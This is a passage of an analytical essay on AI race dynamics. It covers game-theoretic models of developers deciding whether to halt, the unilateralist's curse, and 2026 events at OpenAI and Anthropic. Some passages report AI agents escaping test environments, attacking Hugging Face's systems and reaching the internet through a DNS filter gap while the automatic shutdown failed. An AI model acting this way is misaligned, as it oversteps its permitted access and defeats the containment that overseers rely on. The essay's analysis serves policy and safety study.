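When the risk is below 0.2, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 0.1, if B halts, A gets 8 by continuing and 6 by halting. If B continues, A gets 2.15 by continuing and −1 by halting. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2.15, when they could have had 6 by both halting. A penalty of more than 2 for continuing would make a joint halt stable, and a penalty of more than 3.15 would make halting better even if the other developer continued.

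When the risk is between 0.2 and one third, the developers have an assurance problem, because each prefers to halt only if the other does too. At a risk of 0.25, A gains 1 point by halting if B also halts and loses about 0.94 points if B continues. A should therefore halt if it thinks B is at least 48% likely to do so. This threshold falls quickly as the risk grows, from 88% at 0.21 to 15% at 0.3.

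Above one third, each developer does better by halting, whatever the other does, so fear alone is enough to make both halt without penalties or inspectors.

### What an incident does to the example

Suppose an incident leads A and B to raise their estimates of the risk from 0.1 to 0.25. A joint halt is now stable, which it was not before, but continuing is also stable, and both were already continuing before the incident. Before halting, each has to believe that the other has about an even chance of halting too, and each knows that the other is waiting for the same reassurance. A public commitment or an inspection could now be enough to bring about a halt, although it would have failed when both estimates were 0.1.

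The incident might instead persuade only A. If B still puts the risk at 0.1, B will continue whatever A does. Knowing this, A does best to continue too, because it expects −1.56 from continuing and −2.5 from halting alone. By its own estimate, A then raises the chance of a disaster from 25% to about 44% to avoid being left behind. Better inspection would not help, since it would only confirm that B was still running its systems.

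If the incident raises A's estimate to 0.4, A halts alone. It still thinks B has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 64% if both had continued. B, which thinks the danger is small, expects 8 from continuing instead of 2.15, so A's caution gives the developer that worries least more reason to continue. The more developers there are judging the risk separately, the more likely it is that at least one is like B.

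Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large benefit from mutual cooperation, little harm from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and a heavy loss if nobody cooperates. An incident affects these factors unevenly. In the example, a higher risk encourages cooperation by reducing the gain from exploiting a rival's halt and making it worse for both to continue. But it also makes halting alone worse, because the developer that halts still suffers if its rival causes a disaster. The incident doesn't directly give either developer more reason to trust the other.

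### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The thresholds of 0.2 and one third depend only on the payoffs. The lower threshold is the gain from breaking a joint halt (10 − 6 = 4) divided by the difference between the payoffs for continuing alone safely and for a disaster (10 + 10 = 20). The upper threshold is the loss from halting while a rival continues (5 − 0 = 5) divided by the difference between the payoffs for both continuing safely and for a disaster (5 + 10 = 15).

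If a disaster were worth −100, the risk thresholds for halting would fall to 3.6% and 4.8%, and a developer that put the risk at 10% would halt whatever its rival did. A developer that calls AI a threat to everyone's survival but continues must therefore think its own contribution to the risk is small, care less about the disaster than it claims to, or expect something nearly as bad if a rival gets ahead. People who say competition forces them to continue are usually assuming the last of these.

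The assurance problem can also disappear. If the developer that halted alone received 3 instead of 0, perhaps because it could copy its rival's work later, the upper threshold would fall to 13%, below the lower threshold of 20%. Between 13% and 20%, each developer would want to halt if the other continued and continue if the other halted. This is the game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way, and the likely result is that one developer halts while the other continues.

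The assumption that the two risks are independent matters even more. Suppose the developers' systems share a fault that will cause a disaster if anyone runs them. If B continues, A adds no danger by continuing too, so A gains no safety by halting alone. A joint halt is still stable above a risk of 0.2, but no level of risk now makes halting the best choice whatever the rival does. If the July attack revealed a fault common to all frontier developers' systems, they have more reason to halt together but less reason to halt alone.

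In every version of the example, a joint halt is easier to sustain when both developers share a higher estimate of the danger. How high that estimate must be before it makes a difference varies a great deal between versions, as does the effect of an estimate that only one developer holds.

### A race that only one team can win

Economists and philosophers have built fuller models of the same choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early one, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of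 the time.

A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

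Danger increases with enmity and falls as skill becomes more important relative to risk-taking. It usually increases with the number of teams too. More surprisingly, danger also increases when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. The table gives the chance of a disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
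|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A weak team can win only by neglecting safety, but it won't realise this if it doesn't know it is weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions if a rival is close behind. It can maintain complete safety only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

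These results call for caution when applied to how developers respond to an incident. The dangerous information in the model is about capability, so the results are not a reason to hide evidence that systems misbehave. The teams in the model also cannot halt together, because the race ends only when one of them wins. At the highest enmity, the model assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing. That assumption is doubtful for a disaster that kills the developers along with everyone else.

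### Models in which a halt can be stable

Advocates of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at nearly every intellectual task, often assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but argue that a government that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. They reason that a technology able to overpower any army would also be deadly if its makers lost control of it, could provoke a rival to attack before it was ready, and would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home.

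In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state would gain by switching alone. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above 1 in 9, so they argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

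They also describe how a frightened government might race. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, with results the United States considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back if an agreement and inspections reduced the risk from China to below 10%.

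The difference between this view and the prisoner's dilemma is whether a developer that successfully races alone does better than it would have under mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman value racing alone at 2 and mutual restraint at 10. In the two-developer example, the values were 8 and 6 when the risk was 0.1. A government that fears war and loss of control may accept figures like Katzke and Futerman's, but a company that expects a large market and only a small chance of disaster may not.

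Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the size of the feared loss decide which description applies. In their model, two states choose between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race in which the winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They measure the cost of that catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, their formulas produce three ranges:

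- If the catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, racing together and pausing together are both stable.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. Making the prize less exclusive helps too, since the loser has less to fear.

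An unequal race can end with only one state pausing. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both paused, it prefers to pause whatever the other does, even if a catastrophe would do it almost no harm beyond the lost prize. The trailing state has little chance of winning safely and keeps racing until that harm exceeds about 3.9. But Roussel and colleagues assume that both states assign the same harm to a catastrophe, and they leave differing beliefs to later work. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, though readers can check the algebra.

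The structure can also change in other recent models. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model. The model includes what states earn during the race and their beliefs about its costs and length. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a race model to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

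### Companies that can respond to each other over time

The models described so far mostly treat the decision as a single choice, but real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this possibility, prompted by AI company leaders' calls for pacing in September. It models two firms that care only about profit, each of which can change its speed of development at any time.

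Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can develop AI at full speed. While the leading firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow as its own AI improves and shrink as its rival's improves.

Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs in the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters tend to occur during a race. Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because the extra profit from racing is worth the risk. Above the upper cutoff, racing throughout is not an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival does not. Between the cutoffs, the firms can sustain either racing or pacing.

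Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace together. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on expectations. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider when each firm's progress does more damage to its rival's profits.

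In one of their numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing would get a value of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it raced from the start. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going, which suggests that a modest penalty or subsidy could sometimes stop a race.

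Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if any of them starts racing. The threat works less well when a company can keep its best systems secret. Fudenberg and Koh model this secrecy as a delay between developing an AI system internally and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see the progress. In the range between the cutoffs, a long enough delay can make pacing impossible to sustain, because a cheating firm builds a large lead before anyone responds.

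This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to detect cheating. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

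An incident could come too late to bring about a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that have already advanced beyond safety research remain dangerous during a pause. Two evenly matched firms stop and wait for safety research to catch up if the gap is small, but keep racing if it is large, because waiting would mean years of lost growth while the danger continued. This result depends on firms being unable to reduce the danger by withdrawing existing systems, but real developers often can.

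Fudenberg and Koh also fix the speed of safety research in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of two rivals who face a common danger, does the same, but it suggests an extension in which the players choose their safety spending. Fixing the speed leaves out one benefit of a halt, which is that developers could move staff and computing power from making systems more capable to making them safer.

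*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a disaster more likely once someone builds AGI. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In this model, then, companies can pursue a technology that they would rather nobody invented, even when they judge the danger correctly.

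### What people do in a race experiment

Most of this work is mathematical, and few experiments test whether people behave as it predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people recruited online to run a technology company against one rival. Their analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were tied.

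At the end, a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a 90% risk than at a 60% risk, but they did not find a significant difference. A separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks also did not predict who would choose Unsafe. These results give some reason to doubt that a frightening incident will produce caution by itself, especially since the experimenters' simplified model of the game predicts a switch from starting Unsafe to starting Safe between those two levels of risk.

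Participants responded to each other's choices. In the fullest versions of the analysis, when a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times higher if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, but the estimated effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. The effect also depended on the player's choice in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all of these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the results are associations, which do not show that a rival's choice caused a player's response.

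The experiment also differs from the two-developer example because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players did not have to worry about a rival causing a disaster. The results are therefore some evidence of how competition encourages personal risk-taking, but little evidence of whether people would halt to prevent a shared catastrophe. Chief executives with advisers, shareholders and months to decide may also behave differently from online volunteers who play for about nine rounds.

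Language models are a poor substitute for such volunteers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier models play the same game, first with two companies and then with more, and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did. A race simulated with AI players could therefore miss the variety among human decision-makers that makes at least one of them likely to be reckless.

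### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

Carlsmith cites drug companies as a reason for caution about models like these, which he contrasts with "the concrete mess of social and political reality".

His doubts have some support. Modest changes in the models' assumptions turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem or reverse the effect of more information. The main advance predictions of the one behavioural experiment failed. Many models also assume that finishing first brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for AI, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit is a worst case, since people at AI companies often care about how their products affect others.

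But Askell and colleagues, like Carlsmith, credit drug companies' restraint to outside pressure. Their restraint therefore doesn't show that incentives to cut corners are harmless, and it is weak evidence about what happens without such pressure. It is good evidence that institutions can change companies' incentives. In the two-developer example, outside pressure would act like a penalty for continuing. A large enough penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, and a still larger one removes the problem altogether.

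Askell and colleagues gave several reasons to expect weaker pressure for safety in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, and the developer may not know either. A regulator that cannot measure the danger may be too strict or too lenient. Liability deters a company only if the courts and the company survive the accident and the company can pay for the damage. If AI advances very quickly, these pressures may arrive too late, and companies will have fewer chances to build trust through repeated dealings. Some of this has changed since 2019, as governments have begun testing advanced models and OpenAI has had to answer publicly for its agents' behaviour. But the danger remains hard to measure, as the disagreements over the July attack show.

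AI also differs from drugs in when it can cause harm. A drug can usually harm a patient only after someone takes it, so a regulator can prevent much of the harm by controlling trials and sales. Rules that applied only to product releases would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. To affect AI developers as drug regulation affects drug companies, the rules would have to cover training and internal testing, which competitors and customers see least.

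## How one developer that continues can defeat a halt

Suppose ten developers can build a dangerous class of AI systems, and nine of them stop after an incident. The halt can still fail in two ways. The tenth developer's system may cause the disaster that the others stopped to avoid. Or nothing may go wrong at first, but the tenth developer wins customers and influence, and the others restart to keep its lead from growing.

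These dangers can come from different developers. A small, reckless company with a capable enough system could cause a disaster without taking customers from its rivals. The rest could also be drawn back into the race by a careful company with an excellent product, even if that company never hurts anyone. Even a developer that has stopped training may have this effect if the others cannot see what it is doing in its data centres and suspect that it is still training.

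More developers make both outcomes more likely because, as Carlsmith argues, developers vary in caution, and a larger group is more likely to include a reckless one. He adds that the number of developers matters less when the safety of their systems is correlated. A tenth developer would add little risk if safe systems turned out to be easy for everyone to build, but would add more if safety takes deliberate caution, because that developer might not be careful enough.

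### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions do not remove the problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when any member of a group can take a step that significantly affects all the others, and each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, even if every member cares only about the common good.

A halt holds only if every developer judges that stopping is right, so a single developer that disagrees can end it. The developer with the most favourable view of the danger is like the winning bidder at an auction, who estimated the item's worth highest and so may well have paid too much. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from this "winner's curse", and Carlsmith also mentions it when he discusses incautious AI developers.

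Suppose resuming training would be dangerous. Each developer studies the evidence honestly and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to resume. The chance that five developers all avoid this mistake is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so there is a 23% chance that at least one resumes. With twenty developers, that chance rises to 64%.

Real developers' mistakes are correlated because developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar tests. Suppose that the shared evidence is misleading 10% of the time, perhaps because a popular test misses the fault, and that each developer then has a 32% chance of going wrong. The rest of the time, each has a 2% chance. The average is still 5% per developer, but the mistakes now tend to occur together. The table compares this case with independent mistakes and with the extreme case in which developers always reach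 the same conclusion.

| Number of developers | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 5% |

Correlation therefore makes it less likely that any developer wrongly resumes. But when the mistake happens, more developers make it at once, and in the extreme case no cautious developer is left to object.

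Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage members of such a group from acting alone. They describe three ways to follow it. Members can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. A member that cannot consult the others can take into account that its decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back. Or members can defer to a group procedure, such as a majority vote, even when they think the result is wrong.

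The second method can reverse a developer's conclusion. Imagine five developers who start out thinking a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has an 80% chance of recognising a safe system as safe and, as before, a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous one for safe. A developer whose own tests are favourable would be about 94% confident that the system is safe. If it then supposes that the other four reached the opposite conclusion, its confidence should fall to about 3%.

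A vote also works well under these assumptions. There is about a 0.1% chance that at least three of the five would approve a dangerous system, compared with a 23% chance that at least one would run it if each decided alone. The majority would still approve a safe system 94% of the time. Shared mistakes would make the vote less reliable, and a vote is useful only if those outvoted accept the result.

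*The Unilateralist's Curse* assumes that the members of the group are altruistic, which leaves out much of what makes AI developers hard to restrain. A company that expects large profits from continuing has a reason to read ambiguous evidence favourably, so its chance of a mistake may be well above 5%. It also has little reason to adopt the principle of conformity.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, criticizes the principle and points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support it. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted them down. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea. It is a weaker reason when a mistake is irreversible, since society can reject a dissident's bad theory but may be unable to switch off an AI system that has copied itself to unknown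 computers.

### Which developers matter most

A halt that leaves out the leading developer achieves little. The leader already has the most capable systems, and its lead grows when rivals stop. It is therefore the developer most able to cause new kinds of harm, and its progress puts the most pressure on the others.

If the developer that continues is some months behind the leader, the others have more time. At first it only builds the kinds of systems that the leader has already built and, perhaps, learned to control. If it is six months behind and keeps its old pace, the leader can stop for almost six months before losing first place. In practice the follower may catch up sooner, because followers copy. In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicted that the most advanced hacking ability would not stay with "a small number of leading American labs for long", since techniques spread and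 competitors adapt.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern AI, says that publishing weights speeds up safety research, including his own group's, and spreads power more widely. But he also says that a malicious user can delete the code that enforces safety conditions or retrain the model to remove its safety training.

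Nobody can recall an open-weight model after publishing it, so a later halt covers only its successors. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese. They are some months behind the best models American companies sell, and further behind the strongest models those companies keep to themselves. If the leaders stopped at a level they considered dangerous and open-weight developers carried on, anyone might be able to download a comparable system before long. Training a much better one would still take a developer with a great deal of computing power, which is one reason a halt on training could be worth having even after a dangerous release.

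Developers can also stop selling a model but keep using it themselves. Carlsmith describes "unintentional deployment", in which a system gains influence in the outside world by breaking out of a training or test environment. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they got into Hugging Face's systems from their test environment. Internal use can also speed up the company's next round of research, so a developer that halts only its releases may still increase its lead. Rivals have particular trouble detecting this because they have no product to test.

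### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused part of its work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It announced the first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error to earn rewards) on the latest models the company planned to release.

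The two causes OpenAI gave were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to hack at the level that the company's safety policy calls "Critical". The company had told the news site Axios on 7 August that it could not rule this out, and *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

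According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company had never before paused any of its development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause. OpenAI itself decided to end the pause after strengthening its test environments and extending its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, as did many tasks involving Astra that did not yet meet the new standards.

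After the pause, OpenAI's new monitoring would still require extra computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of what it used to run the monitored models. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for something else.

Only four days earlier, Anthropic had taken a different public position, saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were taking precautions, "but neither is stopping". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed around the beginning of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had done so because of two incidents that had become public in late July, including the one in the British government's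 test. If the two companies' pauses overlapped, each was holding back while the public, and perhaps its rival, had reason to think it was training at full speed.

OpenAI stayed off the market only briefly. By 11 September it had released GPT-6 Astra, about five weeks after saying the model might have reached the Critical level. Demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported concerns that the new model was harder to monitor for misbehaviour.

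The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model was working on a question in an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

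This time OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after checking its repairs and having people try to defeat them. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than continue training the model that had escaped. On 28 September, during the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

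OpenAI restarted work on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then it had barred frontier training from the internet. It announced the restart about three weeks later, on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. There is no public sign that any rival also paused. A rival trying to match the pause would have learned of it several days late and could have stayed paused for weeks after OpenAI resumed.

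The two pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop important work alone and survive commercially, but weak evidence about a long halt. Both were shorter than the gap between OpenAI and a competitor several months behind, so OpenAI risked little of its position. It could also restart once it was satisfied with its repairs. A halt that had to last until researchers solved a hard alignment problem would have no predictable end. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

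Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### The case for a careful leader

Many people who take the danger seriously think that a careful developer should not stop alone. If other companies can build the same systems, its departure will only change who builds them first. The careful developer would also lose access to the strongest models, which it needs for safety research, and much of its influence over competitors and governments. On this view, developers that leave the frontier avoid taking part in dangerous work but make everyone else worse off.

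In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a more ambitious version of this argument. He thinks a responsible company can reduce the danger from its competitors' systems as well as its own, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Detailed public accounts of the risks help society oversee the whole industry. Good practices also attract talented staff, which gives other companies a reason to copy those practices.

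Amodei says he has seen this happen in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits there is a "real tension", because a company has more influence when it is in the lead, but its lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because AI promises great benefits. He believes that people can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came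 to believe differently, we would stop". In the meantime, he wants the industry to slow down.

The events of the summer give this account some support. Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to show which was more attentive to safety, though neither wanted to slow down so much that it lost customers. Both paused some training and built systems to detect and stop dangerous behaviour by their models. But they also faced pressures other than competition for a good reputation. Both had just suffered embarrassing incidents, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development.

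### Replies to the careful-leader argument

Every developer can make the same argument about itself. Bengio notes that each American company believes it must develop the technology before the others because only it will deploy it morally, but they cannot all be right. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, since the company that most overrates its own care will be the most willing to continue for this reason.

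A careful developer may also make its rivals less careful. Suppose a reckless developer with no serious competitor would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful developer with a 10% chance of causing one then enters the race, and the competition raises the reckless developer's chance to 30%. If only the winner's system matters and each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is the average of the two, which is still 20%. The risk falls to 16% if the careful developer has a 70% chance of winning, and rises to 24% if it has a 30% chance. If both developers run their systems and the risks are independent, the chance of a disaster is 37%.

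Amodei's answer to this problem is the Race to the Top, which is supposed to lower the rival's risk. In the example, a careful developer that brought its rival's risk down from 20% to 15% would help even if it always lost the race. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a leading company does more to improve its rivals' practices or to speed them up. Amodei's recruitment stories are evidence that competitors respond to particular practices, but they do not measure how much faster competitors move because Anthropic is ahead.

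Competition can also lead careful developers to lower their standards. Carlsmith describes companies that deploy systems that fail their own safety standards because they expect a competitor to deploy something worse. Each decision may be reasonable, but a company that always compares itself with its worst rival has no fixed point at which it must stop.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, makes a similar criticism from experience in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He says competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. If he is right, the difference in care between the leading companies is smaller than their records suggest, and so is the benefit of having one of them in front.

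On 8 October Bengio went further and asked safety-minded employees of frontier AI companies to quit. In his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of shipping the next model. He rejected the claim that one company or country must win because the others would be worse, since in his view none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He also wrote that he himself had once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved.

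Bengio grants that employees have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that the public lacks. His advice also recreates the careful-leader problem inside each company. If only the most cautious employees leave, those who remain will be less cautious on average, and the company may hire replacements who worry less. Leaving does more good if it deprives the company of scarce skills or strengthens outside scrutiny. Benton, for example, was moving to METR.

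The prospect of departures may have more effect than the departures themselves. Freedman argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused in August. Employees can also speak out without resigning. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, important staff members who remained publicly endorsed his view (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

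Bengio has his own interest here, since he invites readers to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Critics doubt that its approach is technically sound and fear that it will arrive too late to matter, because frontier systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. If the critics are right, employees who move to LawZero may have little influence over the systems released first.

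On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others said training should stop.

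This is close to the situation Carlsmith predicted, in which cautious people know a system is dangerous but its developer carries on. It also shows how much room Amodei's promise to stop leaves for disagreement. An employee who thinks the fault is fixable can believe that safe AI is possible and keep training, while a colleague who has seen the same tests thinks it is time to stop.

According to Axios, staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping a model internal also would not reassure a competitor, which would see no new product but still have to assume that the model was helping to build the next one.

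## Whether competing companies can agree to slow down together

A developer that will not stop alone might stop if its rivals did too. In September 2026 the heads of four leading American AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down, so that month is the best available test of whether competitors can agree to do so. The companies had little reason to trust one another, and none could see inside the others' laboratories. Slowing down also threatened their profits, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

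### From the open letter to the joint call

In a June essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought that pausing alone would only change which company led. Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, read this as a market leader saying that it was prepared to halt its most lucrative work on that condition.

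On 28 July, a week after OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing how fast capabilities improve, without stopping development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted their explanation that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

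Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, echoed the warning. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin lists the Hugging Face attack, growing evidence of misuse and the build-up of such warnings among the reasons the public began to pay attention.

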